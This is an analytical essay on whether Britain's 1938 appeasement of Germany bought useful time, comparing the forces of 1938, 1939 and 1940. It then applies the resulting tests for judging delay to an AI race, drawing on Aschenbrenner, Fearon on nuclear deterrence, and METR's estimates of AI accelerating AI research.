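What Chamberlain intended is a separate question from whether the delay was wise and how Britain used it, because a government can delay a war without planning to, and a planned delay can turn out badly.

Ripsman and Levy give the fullest statement of the buying-time thesis in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008). They distinguish between concessions meant to remove a rival's grievances for good, to quieten a lesser enemy so that the state can deal with a greater one, and to gain time to arm and find allies. They argue that Britain mainly wanted time. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. By March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, these leaders believed that Germany was already ahead and that British rearmament would reverse the balance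 by the end of the decade. The argument builds on Ripsman and Levy's 2007 article about why Britain and France never launched a preventive war on Germany.

Much in the British papers fits the view that Britain was playing for time while it rearmed. In 1934 a committee of senior officials named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" against whom Britain should plan. At the end of 1936 Sir Robert Vansittart, the head of the Foreign Office, wrote that the Foreign Office's task was to hold the situation until at least 1939. In January 1938 Chamberlain told an American correspondent that Britain had to adjust its foreign policy to its circumstances until it had finished arming.

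The clearest example is a note that Hastings Ismay, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, wrote on 20 September 1938, ten days before the Munich agreement, on whether Britain should fight Germany now or later. He accepted that Germany would gain from absorbing Czechoslovakia and might increase its lead in bombers, but he thought Britain could greatly improve its air defences and so remove Germany's only chance of a quick victory. He concluded that "time is in our favour" and that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months.

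Four days later Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he had flown up the Thames that morning and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He said Britain was in no position to justify "waging a war to-day in order to prevent a war hereafter", a clear rejection of preventive war. But at the same meeting he said that Hitler would not deliberately deceive a man he respected. Earlier that month Chamberlain had called Hitler a lunatic in a letter to his sister. After their first meeting he described Hitler to her as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". An essay on History News Network cites the later letter as evidence that Chamberlain hoped to avoid war altogether.

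Peden's *Sir Horace Wilson and Appeasement* (2010) finds that what Wilson said and did broadly supports Parker's account, particularly over Munich. According to an aide to the foreign secretary, Wilson was relaxed about rearmament in early 1938 because he thought appeasement would probably lead to disarmament. This suggests that he did not see appeasement only as a way to gain time.

Andrew Barros, Talbot Imlay and Evan Resnick soon challenged the thesis in the same journal, in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (2009), where Ripsman and Levy also defended their reading. Christopher Layne had already proposed a variant, which Pischedda (2022) sums up in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*. Layne thinks Chamberlain wanted time to become strong enough to avoid war, not to fight one. British bombers would threaten German cities while fighters and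 the navy denied Hitler a quick win, forcing him to negotiate. This fits a July 1939 letter in which Chamberlain said Britain needed defences strong enough that the other side would not find victory worth the losses.

Peter Trubowitz and Peter Harris put more weight on domestic politics, arguing in *When states appease* (2014) that leaders tend to appease when a foreign threat demands spending that their political priorities rule out. Chamberlain saw himself as a social reformer, and his party needed working-class votes. In March 1936 the Cabinet agreed that rearmament must not restrict social services. Concessions to Hitler let Chamberlain reduce the danger without giving up his domestic goals. This explains why Britain wanted a cheap policy better than it explains the choice made in one week of September 1938, when ministers were thinking more about bombs and Czech forts than about housing.

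Ripsman and Levy's argument is strongest for the officials and military planners. Their claim that British leaders did not expect to avoid war fits Chamberlain less well, at least from the middle of September. He seems to have wanted a lasting settlement and to have regarded rearmament as insurance in case he did not get one. A leader with those aims would welcome a delay but might not hurry to use it to rearm.

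### Whether the delay was wise

Delay made sense only if Britain was gaining strength faster than Germany. The American historian Williamson Murray argued in 1984 that Germany gained more, and that Britain and France would have won a war in 1938 at much lower cost. Pischedda accepts this and asks how ministers who were trying to buy time could have overlooked it. They may have compared the two sides and miscalculated, but he prefers an explanation that psychologists call competition neglect, in which people judge their prospects by their own abilities and forget that their competitors are improving too. He cites a Disney executive's explanation of why studios release so many big films on the same holiday weekends, which is that each studio considers its own film and marketing and forgets that the others are doing the same.

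On this view, British ministers asked whether Britain would be better prepared in 1939, but not whether it would be better prepared relative to Germany. The distinction is useful, but Ismay's note does not fit it well, because he did consider German gains. He judged that they mattered less than air defence because he thought Britain could lose quickly only through a knockout blow from the air. If he was wrong, he misjudged which weapons would decide the war.

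Some historians think Britain should have done much more than stand by the Czechs. Niall Ferguson, for example, has argued that it should have conscripted its unemployed and fought a preventive war. Watt, on the other hand, doubted the view of some of Chamberlain's critics that German generals would have overthrown Hitler if Chamberlain had stood firm.

Britain rearmed unevenly after Munich. In autumn 1938 the Air Ministry asked for a much larger programme. Wilson advised that Britain could not match German output without putting the aircraft industry on a war footing, and that Hitler would take an announcement of this as a sign that Britain meant to sabotage the agreement. The Cabinet gave priority to fighters and ordered only enough bombers to keep the factories and their workers busy. On 31 October Chamberlain complained to his colleagues that people were putting false emphasis on rearmament,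 as though Munich had made more of it necessary. The historian Tim Bouverie told History Hit (2019) that for this reason he does not think appeasement gave Britain a breathing space to rearm, and that buying time was not an argument people used then.

Ismay's note shows that at least one senior official did use the argument for delay. Bouverie is right that Chamberlain refused to speed up rearmament, but Britain could still gain from earlier orders. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Cabinet had authorised the Air Ministry to take every aircraft that industry could build, up to 12,000 over two years. Peden credits this decision with closing the gap in aircraft production, and British output overtook Germany's in September 1939. The delay therefore helped the air force, whatever Chamberlain intended. The army, which would have to fight in France, gained far less, and the government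 decided to double its part-time reserve, the Territorial Army, only after the fall of Prague.

### Munich as a lesson

Politicians have mostly ignored these arguments. DiMuccio (1998), in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations*, found that journalists, officials and even many international relations scholars disregarded the research and kept the view of appeasement that had formed after the policy failed. To them, the lesson of Munich is that aggressors must be stopped early.

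*Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005), a study for the US Army War College, traces this lesson through American decisions on war. Eisenhower used it in 1954 to seek British support for intervention in Indochina. Lyndon Johnson said that if he left Vietnam he would be doing what Chamberlain did, and Richard Nixon agreed with the comparison. Ronald Reagan used the 1930s to argue for a larger military budget, George H. W. Bush to oppose Iraq's seizure of Kuwait, and Bill Clinton to justify war over Kosovo. In August 2002 Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, argued for invading Iraq by saying that attacking Hitler in 1938 would have brought war on at once, but a less terrible one than the war that followed. The New Republic recounts that Senator Ted Cruz later called the nuclear deal with Iran the worst betrayal since Munich.

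Record objects that the Munich analogy treats every aggressor as insatiable, when most want something limited. He does not think that all these wars were wrong. Hitler wanted to rule Europe and could not do so without war, so Record thinks that Hitler could be neither appeased nor deterred. North Vietnam wanted only Indochina. Saddam Hussein was brutal and reckless, but by 2003 twelve years of war and sanctions had broken his power to threaten others.

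Leaders can also let an analogy replace their own analysis. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to fight in Vietnam. He found that officials used comparisons with Munich, Korea and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu to decide what sort of conflict it was, how much was at stake and whether force would work, and not only to justify a policy they had already chosen. People tend to choose the case that comes to mind most easily, often because of a superficial likeness, and then keep relying on it when the facts no longer fit.

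Munich comes to mind because it ended so badly. Crises in which a concession satisfied the other side do not become famous, so anyone who reasons from famous cases will overestimate how often concessions lead to war. A proper estimate would require collecting crises in which states made concessions and crises in which they stood firm, then counting how many of each were followed by further demands. Even Munich alone is a poor guide, because a reader of Churchill would conclude that it is better to fight early, and a reader of Ismay that waiting a year may be better. Which of them is right depends on the balance of forces in 1938, which people ignore when they use Munich as a slogan.

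The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how badly the Munich analogy can mislead. President John F. Kennedy told Americans that the 1930s had taught them not to let aggression go unchecked. But when he chose a naval blockade over bombing the Soviet missiles, the head of the air force, General Curtis LeMay, told him the choice was almost as bad as Munich. Kennedy kept to the blockade and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the concession did not lead to a larger war.

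## Military strength in 1938 compared with 1939 and 1940

In September 1938 Oliver Stanley, who headed the Board of Trade, asked what the military balance would be a year later if Britain and France gave up Czechoslovakia and then had to fight Germany anyway. Murray (2014), restating the case from his 1984 book, thinks this may have been the most important question the Cabinet faced. Stanley asked it so late that the Chiefs of Staff never completed a study, and the Cabinet never discussed it.

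The Chiefs' advice in March, that nothing could keep the German army out of Bohemia, was a reply to a request from Chamberlain, which History Commons reprints. He asked them to examine two alternatives. Britain could join France, Czechoslovakia and any of five other countries in promising to resist Germany by force, or it could promise to support France if France went to war for the Czechs. He did not ask them to consider a war in 1939 against a Germany that already had the Czech forts and factories.

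*Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet* (Ismay, 1938) came closest to answering Stanley. It listed what Germany would gain from absorbing Czechoslovakia, including more prestige, greater war potential and probably stronger armies to send west. Ismay still advised waiting, "provided that we make the necessary effort" to improve Britain's air defences. Slate (2013) reports that he sent the note to Sir Horace Wilson and to the minister for the coordination of defence, which may be why the Cabinet did not debate it. Murray is right that there was no full study, but one senior official had considered the disadvantages of waiting.

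### The forces at three dates

Many of the figures below come from Murray and from Grimwood's *Aftermath of Munich*, a London School of Economics thesis on British rearmament between Munich and the war.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 | May to July 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British fighter squadrons | 29 | about 39 | 52 |
| Squadrons with Hurricanes or Spitfires | 5, and 1 converting | 26 | 44 |
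| Fighters delivered in the month | 40 | 93 | 446 (June) |
| British radar | Thames estuary | most of Britain | being extended to the west |
| British divisions for the continent | 2, under-equipped | 5 in France by late 1939 | 10 in France |
| German armoured divisions | 3, with light tanks | 6 | 10, of which 3 had Czech tanks |
| Luftwaffe | little more than half of its aircraft ready; bases in Germany | 3,609 front-line aircraft; bases in Germany | bases in France, the Low Countries and Norway |
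| German submarines | 36 | 57, of which 26 were fit for the Atlantic | about 50, with French Atlantic ports from July |
| German raw materials | oil stocks almost gone | Czech stocks; Soviet supplies beginning | Soviet supplies; Swedish iron ore secure |

British air defence improved greatly after Munich. At the time of the crisis, about one fighter squadron in six had modern aircraft, and the Hurricanes' guns would not fire above 15,000 feet. The first Spitfire squadron had begun receiving its aircraft only in August, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1938*. Britain had 334 of the 960 heavy anti-aircraft guns it thought it needed, and 290 of those were old 3-inch models. It had no modern light anti-aircraft guns. In a report on the crisis quoted in Crossland's *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, the Air Ministry conceded that preparedness was "not at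 a high level".

British aircraft production also caught up with Germany's. In 1938 Germany built 5,235 aircraft and Britain built 2,827. In 1939 Germany built 8,295 and Britain 7,940, and in 1940 Germany built 10,247 and Britain 15,049. More than half of the British aircraft built in 1939 were trainers or miscellaneous types, so total output is only a rough guide to fighting strength.

On land Germany gained far more than Britain, going from three armoured divisions to ten in under two years. Britain had no armoured division in France when the Germans attacked in May 1940. At sea Britain was well ahead throughout, with 161 destroyers in 1938 to Germany's 22. Murray describes Germany's 1938 submarine fleet as a handful of boats, none fully ready for combat, so the nominal total of 36 overstates the threat.

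### Murray's case that Germany was weaker in 1938

Murray argues that Germany had barely enough divisions for a campaign against Czechoslovakia, which left only a handful to face France. Czechoslovakia had mountains along much of its border, an army of about 35 divisions and better equipment than Poland would have a year later. If Poland had joined the war against Germany, it would have tied down another German army in Silesia. German officers knew how exposed Germany was. In July 1938 naval captain Hellmuth Heye wrote that fighting Britain and France would be "militarily speaking, a lost war".

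In 1938 the Luftwaffe was halfway through replacing its aircraft. Many pilots were poorly trained and accidents were frequent. After the crisis, the Luftwaffe's supply chief reported a constant lack of reserves, even to replace aircraft lost in accidents. A staff officer in the air fleet that would have attacked Britain thought it could do only minor damage. The bombers would have had to fly from Germany, because the Luftwaffe did not yet have the French and Belgian airfields it used in the Battle of Britain.

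Murray thinks the German economy was in as much trouble as the armed forces. Germany had plenty of coal but had to import most of its oil, rubber, manganese and high-grade iron ore, and it was short of the foreign currency to pay for them. Preparing to attack the Czechs while building fortifications opposite France strained the economy further. By the end of September 1938, German petroleum stocks were nearly exhausted, and Romania was about to stop deliveries. The Reich Defence Committee judged that "a catastrophe" would have been inevitable if the tension had lasted beyond 10 October.

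Murray's text dates that judgement to early October, but his footnote dates the document to 15 December. The later date fits the wording better, since the committee was describing a danger that had passed. The document is good evidence of strain, although officials competing for scarce steel and currency may have had reason to exaggerate. Stronger evidence came in January 1939, when Hitler cut the armed forces' allocation of steel by 30 per cent, copper by 20 per cent and aluminium by 47 per cent.

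Adam Tooze describes the same shortages in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), his economic history of Nazi Germany. He doubts that they forced Hitler into war, but he thinks Hitler chose to fight in 1939 partly because he expected Britain, France and the United States to outbuild Germany if he waited. The shortages support Murray's case, because an economy so short of materials in peacetime would have struggled under a British blockade in 1938. Hitler's expectation also supports Ismay's case, because it means he thought time was on Britain's side.

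The blockade would have hurt Germany most in 1938 because it had no other supplier. In August 1939 Hitler made his pact with Stalin, and Soviet deliveries reduced the blockade's effect. Murray sees little chance that the Soviet Union would have supplied Germany a year earlier.

Germany also seized weapons from Czechoslovakia. Hitler boasted of taking 1,582 aircraft, 2,175 field guns, 469 armoured vehicles and more than a million rifles, though a Czechoslovak source gives the number of aircraft as 1,231. Grimwood says the weapons could equip fifteen infantry divisions, while Murray counts four, plus the Waffen SS divisions that invaded France. The estimates may differ partly because Germany did not keep everything it seized, selling many of the weapons to Balkan countries for hard currency. Both say the captured tanks equipped three of Germany's ten armoured divisions in 1940, including Erwin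 Rommel's.

Most of this came from the occupation of Prague in March 1939, not from the Munich agreement itself. The Sudetenland had about a third of Czechoslovakia's jobs in iron, steel and metal goods, but only a fifth of those in mechanical engineering. The Škoda arms works at Plzeň stayed on the Czech side of the new border. But the Czechs could no longer defend that border without their forts, so anyone answering Stanley's question in September 1938 should have counted Škoda as a likely German gain.

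Finally, Murray argues that Britain wasted the six months after Munich. The navy got twenty escort vessels, some minesweepers and permission to dredge two harbours. It also got approval to buy 2,200 tons of armour plate from Czechoslovakia, four months before Germany took over the country. Chamberlain resisted spending more on the army until late February 1939.

Murray's charge is fair for the army but too harsh for the air force, whose record on fighters is more mixed. In November 1938 the Cabinet approved 3,700 more fighters and agreed to order half immediately. Murray objects that this only lengthened the existing contracts from two years to three, without raising the monthly rate. Yet deliveries rose from 40 in September to 117 in March, mostly on earlier orders. The official history of war production, in *From Peace to War, October 1938 to June 1940*, dates a new phase of rearmament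 from the Munich crisis, though it agrees that the country was not yet making its greatest effort.

Murray also cites a paper in which the Chiefs of Staff were suddenly more hopeful. They expected no quick results, but the empire's resources and doubts about German morale gave them "confidence as to the ultimate outcome". Murray dates the paper to 23 September in his text and 24 September in his footnote. The footnote is more likely to be right because it cites the archived document itself. The date matters a little because Chamberlain told the Cabinet on the 24th that Britain was in no position to justify war, and a paper finished that day may have come too late to influence the meeting.

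Murray suspects that the Chiefs had earlier given too bleak an assessment to get more money for defence. Gibbs finds in the official history, *Grand Strategy*, that the Chiefs largely supported appeasement despite occasional disagreements, and that their views on strategy ended up very close to those of ministers.

### The case for waiting

Even if Murray is mostly right about Germany, war in 1938 might still have gone badly because France was unlikely to attack. In late September, French experts told their government that Germany had 6,000 serviceable aircraft to France's 1,500 and was building 800 a month to France's 50. According to E-International Relations, the French air force also wanted another eighteen months of peace to catch up. Germany actually built only about 436 aircraft a month in 1938, but French ministers had to decide using the figures they had.

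Historians disagree about how much to blame France's leaders. Robert Young is fairly sympathetic to their plan for a long defensive war, while Jean-Baptiste Duroselle called his book on the period *La Décadence*. Stephen Schuker has argued that weak finances had already left France unable to act when Germany entered the Rhineland in 1936. All three accounts make a quick French offensive in 1938 look improbable. In September 1939, the French army advanced a few miles into the Saar and then withdrew while Germany conquered Poland.

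If France had stayed behind its fortifications, the Czechs would have faced most of the German army alone. Germany's annexation of Austria had exposed their southern border, where their defences were weaker, and the country had a large German-speaking minority. A quick defeat would have given Hitler the Škoda works, less any damage from the fighting, in October 1938 instead of March 1939. Murray thinks the Czechs could have held out longer. P. E. Caquet, in *The Balance of Forces on the Eve of Munich* (2018), also rates the Czech army highly and thinks the Allies were better placed in 1938 than later.

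It was also doubtful that Britain's possible allies would help. Murray himself says Poland was undecided. It hoped to attack Germany if Britain and France fought, and to take a piece of Czechoslovakia if they did not. When they did not fight, it took the territory. The Soviet Union had no border with either Germany or Czechoslovakia, and Poland and Romania were reluctant to let its army through. Neutrality laws made help from the United States unlikely. Grimwood finds that every Dominion except New Zealand strongly opposed a stand against Germany.

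Opinion in the Dominions changed quickly after Munich. In January 1939 the minister responsible for them warned that if Germany invaded Holland and Britain did nothing, the Dominions would conclude that "our sun had set". When war came in September, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa all joined. Their support was a gain from waiting that counts of tanks and aircraft leave out.

Air defence remains the main argument that Britain gained from delay. Sir John Slessor, who worked on the RAF's plans, remembered his "profound relief" that Britain did not have to find out in 1938 how dangerous a German air attack would be. Air Marshal Sir Robert Saundby made the argument with numbers in a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past's *Britain's 1939 Defences*. He estimated that Germany had three times as many modern aircraft as Britain at the time of Munich. If each side then added as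 many aircraft as Britain started with, the ratio would fall from three to one to two to one. Britain could therefore gain from delay even if Germany built just as many aircraft.

Saundby's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the two air forces would fight under the same conditions on both dates. In 1940 the Luftwaffe attacked from airfields just across the Channel, which Germany held only because it had defeated France and the Low Countries. Ferguson notes in *Pity of Peace* that when the RAF estimated in 1934 that Germany could drop 150 tons of bombs a day on England, it assumed that Germany had occupied the Low Countries. So the air threat that Britain delayed war to prepare for depended largely on a defeat on land, and waiting had made that defeat more likely.

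The RAF also lost 386 Hurricanes and 67 Spitfires in the battle for France, according to *'Battle of Britain Despatch' by Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding*. Those 453 aircraft were slightly more than all the fighters that British factories delivered in the six months after Munich. Churchill similarly objected to looking at one sector alone. He wrote in his memoirs, in a passage reprinted by the International Churchill Society (2015), that modern wars involve "the whole vast balance of the war-front".

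### What the comparison can show

In May 1940 France had about 3,000 tanks to Germany's 2,400, but it lost in six weeks. The balance of forces that April gave good reason to predict a stalemate, as many people did. Germany won because it concentrated its armour in the Ardennes and the French were slow to react. Numbers were a poor guide to the result in 1940, so comparing forces in 1938 cannot prove that Germany would have lost then.

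Comparisons of military strength can rule out some outcomes of a war in 1938. Germany could not have repeated its 1940 victory with three divisions of light tanks, or fought the Battle of Britain from airfields in Germany. So there is little basis for the common fear that an earlier war would have gone like 1940, but with fewer Spitfires. Murray makes this point against historians who change one event and keep everything after it the same.

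The same warning applies to Murray. He expects a war begun in 1938 to have been long, with the blockade slowly wearing Germany down. For that to happen, British and French voters would have had to keep supporting a war over the Sudetenland after Czechoslovakia had fallen, and Stalin would have had to refuse the kind of deal he made in 1939. Hitler would also have had reasons to change his plans. All of this is plausible, but comparing the weapons each side had in September 1938 cannot show whether it would have happened.

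The evidence favours Murray on the comparison of military strength. Between Munich and May 1940, Germany gained on land and escaped the worst of its shortages, while Britain gained in the air and in support from the Dominions. Britain became better able to survive alone, but France became more likely to fall. It is less certain that war in 1938 would have been better for Britain, though the balance of forces suggests it would have been. The largest unknown is what would have happened to the French government under the strain.

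We also know things that ministers did not. They could not inspect the Luftwaffe's repair records, and they wrongly believed that Germany could deliver a knockout blow. Some encouraging news did reach London, including warnings from German officers about how unprepared they were, which Murray says Chamberlain dismissed. A staff study of Stanley's question would have relied on the same poor intelligence about the Luftwaffe. But it would have required the Chiefs to estimate what Germany could do with Škoda, which they could have done without secret intelligence.

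### Four tests for a plan to wait

The comparison suggests four tests for any claim that delay favors one's own side, whether the rivals are building aircraft or AI. Ismay's note meets some of them but not others.

An estimate of who gains from delay has to compare both sides' strength, not just measure one's own. British fighter deliveries in the first half of 1939 were about 2.7 times those in the last half of 1938, but that alone could not show whether Britain was gaining, because Germany was building more aircraft too. The answer also depends on what is compared. By Saundby's reckoning, the ratio of aircraft improved while the gap in numbers stayed the same, and a count of armoured divisions would have shown Britain falling further behind. Judging who gains from delay therefore requires deciding which forces would settle the war.

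Waiting can also strengthen the rival. An asset that changes sides counts twice, because one side loses it and the other gains it. Suppose that two alliances each have a strength of 10 and one gives up an ally worth 2. If the rival can use all of that strength, the balance becomes 8 to 12, and the side that made the concession has to add 4 to draw level. Germany could not use the Czech army, only its weapons and factories. If the weapons and factories were worth 1, the balance would be 8 to 11, and the side that waited would still have to add 3 before it gained anything from the delay. Ismay listed these German gains but treated them as gains that better air defence could outweigh.

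The value of waiting also depends on whether the side that waits uses the time. The Air Ministry already had its orders and factories in place, and in the first half of 1939 it received 3,753 aircraft, 19 per cent more than planned. The army had neither in place, and British factories delivered only 125 cruiser and infantry tanks in the eleven months between Munich and the war, then 134 in the first four months of the war. Chamberlain resisted creating a Ministry of Supply to organise production until spring 1939, and by then the army faced a wait of 50 to 60 weeks for machine tools. The ministry began full operation on 1 August, a month before the war.

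Finally, the estimate has to include allies at both dates. In March 1938, Chamberlain left the Soviet Union and Poland off the list of possible partners he asked the Chiefs to consider. Britain had ten divisions in France by May 1940, eight more than it could have sent in 1938, but those eight replaced less than a quarter of the 35 Czech divisions it had lost. Poland partly filled the gap in 1939, but Germany defeated it in about five weeks. Churchill replied to Acland in a letter of 9 October 1938 that for several years Britain had had no chance of catching up except through a grand alliance "coupled with intense national effort", and that the loss of Czechoslovakia had destroyed that possibility. He was too pessimistic about the Dominions and, in the long run, about the United States and the Soviet Union, though those two joined the war only in 1941, and only because they were attacked.

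## Whether time favours the leader in advanced AI

The argument for acting early in AI is less straightforward than the usual case for preventive war, because its proponents usually think a lead in AI will grow by itself but also fear that the leader may soon lose it. These beliefs are in tension, since the leader would have no need to hurry if leads always grew, and nobody would ever gain a decisive strategic advantage if they always shrank.

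Aschenbrenner reconciles the two beliefs by applying them to different periods. A rival can catch up by building more or by stealing until AI systems can do AI research, and after that the country that got there first pulls away. On this view, the few years before that point decide the contest.

### From a small lead to military dominance

AI companies improve their models by using more computing power and finding better algorithms. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks algorithms probably account for at least half of the progress. He expects an intelligence explosion to begin once AI systems can do the research on algorithms themselves.

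When progress speeds up, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in ability. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and ability on some scale doubles every six months. The leader is always twice as able as the follower. If progress becomes four times as fast for both, a six-month lead contains four doublings, and the leader is sixteen times as able.

Aschenbrenner expects this lead in research to spread to weapons and factories. He thinks a century of military development could happen in less than a decade, and that economic growth might reach tens of per cent a year. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, and swarms of mouse-sized drones could find and disable the enemy's nuclear forces. He thinks that if the intelligence explosion is fast, the first superintelligences might not need the factories, because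 they could shut down older militaries by hacking.

He wrote this in June 2024 and disagreed with the many Americans who thought export controls had already ruled China out as a competitor. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip cost only two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance, and China could afford the difference because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Its weak point was algorithms, but he thought the essential recipes were simple enough to explain in an hour's phone call, so China could catch up by stealing them.

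Aschenbrenner has little faith in a treaty, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a country that cheats gains everything. He cites the naval limits of the 1920s as an example of arms control that broke down while technology was changing. He instead wants the United States to get so far ahead that China knows it cannot win, and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for safety rules.

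A promise of this kind is not credible in Fearon's 1995 model, so China would still have a motive to strike first. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this, since he expects a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters while there is still time.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

How much risk a government should run to prevent a rival's decisive lead in AI depends on whether its nuclear weapons would still work against that rival. Powell's condition implied that two states able to ruin each other should never fight a preventive war, but it assumed that a later war would be as destructive as one today. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could win later with almost no destruction. Suppose a war now would destroy nine-tenths of the prize, and the side that is falling behind has an even chance of winning what remains. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the prize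 to that side. If its rival will soon be able to take everything, peace is worth close to nothing, so in the model even this war is the better choice. Peace would be better if the rival could reliably promise the weaker side a tenth of the prize, or if AI left its nuclear weapons working.

Fearon thinks nuclear deterrents would keep working. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he explains that a state once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a weak state with nuclear weapons can threaten the cities directly. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He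 compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so a side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer one.

To escape this, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or block almost every warhead fired back. A first strike on that scale has thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose the attacker must destroy 60 submarines, mobile launchers and bunkers, and has a 99 per cent chance with each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 60 only about 55 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each target, it succeeds 94 per cent of the time, which still leaves about one chance in seventeen of losing cities. The attacker's main difficulty is that it could not know which of these figures applied.

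The defender can also make the attacker's task harder without advanced AI. It can build decoys, move launchers at random, and cut its command systems off from outside networks. It could hide submarines in large lakes or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon notes that Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently because it worried about American missile defence. Deterrence that relied on bombs hidden in foreign cities would be much more dangerous than today's, and he accepts that efforts to restore the balance would bring new risks.

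In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, reach much the same view. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater, and a single one can carry up to 200 warheads, so a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would still expose the attacker to vast damage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on command networks is the most plausible route to a disarming strike, but an attacker cannot test such an attack without risking war, and some states have systems designed to retaliate even if their commanders are cut off.

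Their confidence, however, depends on other states adapting as fast as AI turns into military advantage. If those states adapt more slowly, there will be periods when a nuclear arsenal is vulnerable. The threatened state might not notice, because outsiders would see little sign that a rival had become better at analysing its existing satellite and sonar data. Some adaptations, such as putting netting over a road, are quick, but new submarines take years to build.

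Fearon and the Carnegie researchers make a strong case that no sane leader would trust an untested first strike. Their argument is less reassuring about fear, because a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might still attack or put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

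AI could also shift power in conflicts where neither side would use nuclear weapons. Fearon expects early users to gain something like the edge that drones gave Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh, and he mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But it takes time to put an idea into production and train units to use it, and he suspects that the largest gains would go to whichever country reorganised its defence industry best, which depends on politics as much as on AI. He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

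### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad benchmark index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

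Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Overall progress comes from both computing power and algorithms, so if growth in computing power has not sped up, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Research on algorithms needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of their speed-up to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

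The feedback loop seems to have started, but it could still stall. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of chips for experiments does not prevent all large gains. But a shortage could still limit progress later, or algorithms might work only at larger scales of training. In either case, the lead would depend on who had more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

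The estimate of 1.9 is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so outsiders cannot check the argument that persuaded METR.

Measured progress is also concentrated in work that a computer can check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's November update on public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's employees judged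 none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choices about which research to do are similarly hard to verify, as are judgements about whether a new weapon will work in a war nobody has fought.

Forecasts have moved earlier but still disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In November 2026 Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation of its research by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Experts who follow the subject closely were too cautious about 2026. That is a reason to take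 fast scenarios seriously, though it is little guide to how quickly faster AI research would strengthen an army.

### The tests from 1938 applied to AI

METR's figures compare Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. British fighter deliveries in 1939 had the same limitation as a measure of Britain's position against Germany. The first of the four tests drawn from the Munich crisis is how both sides are changing.

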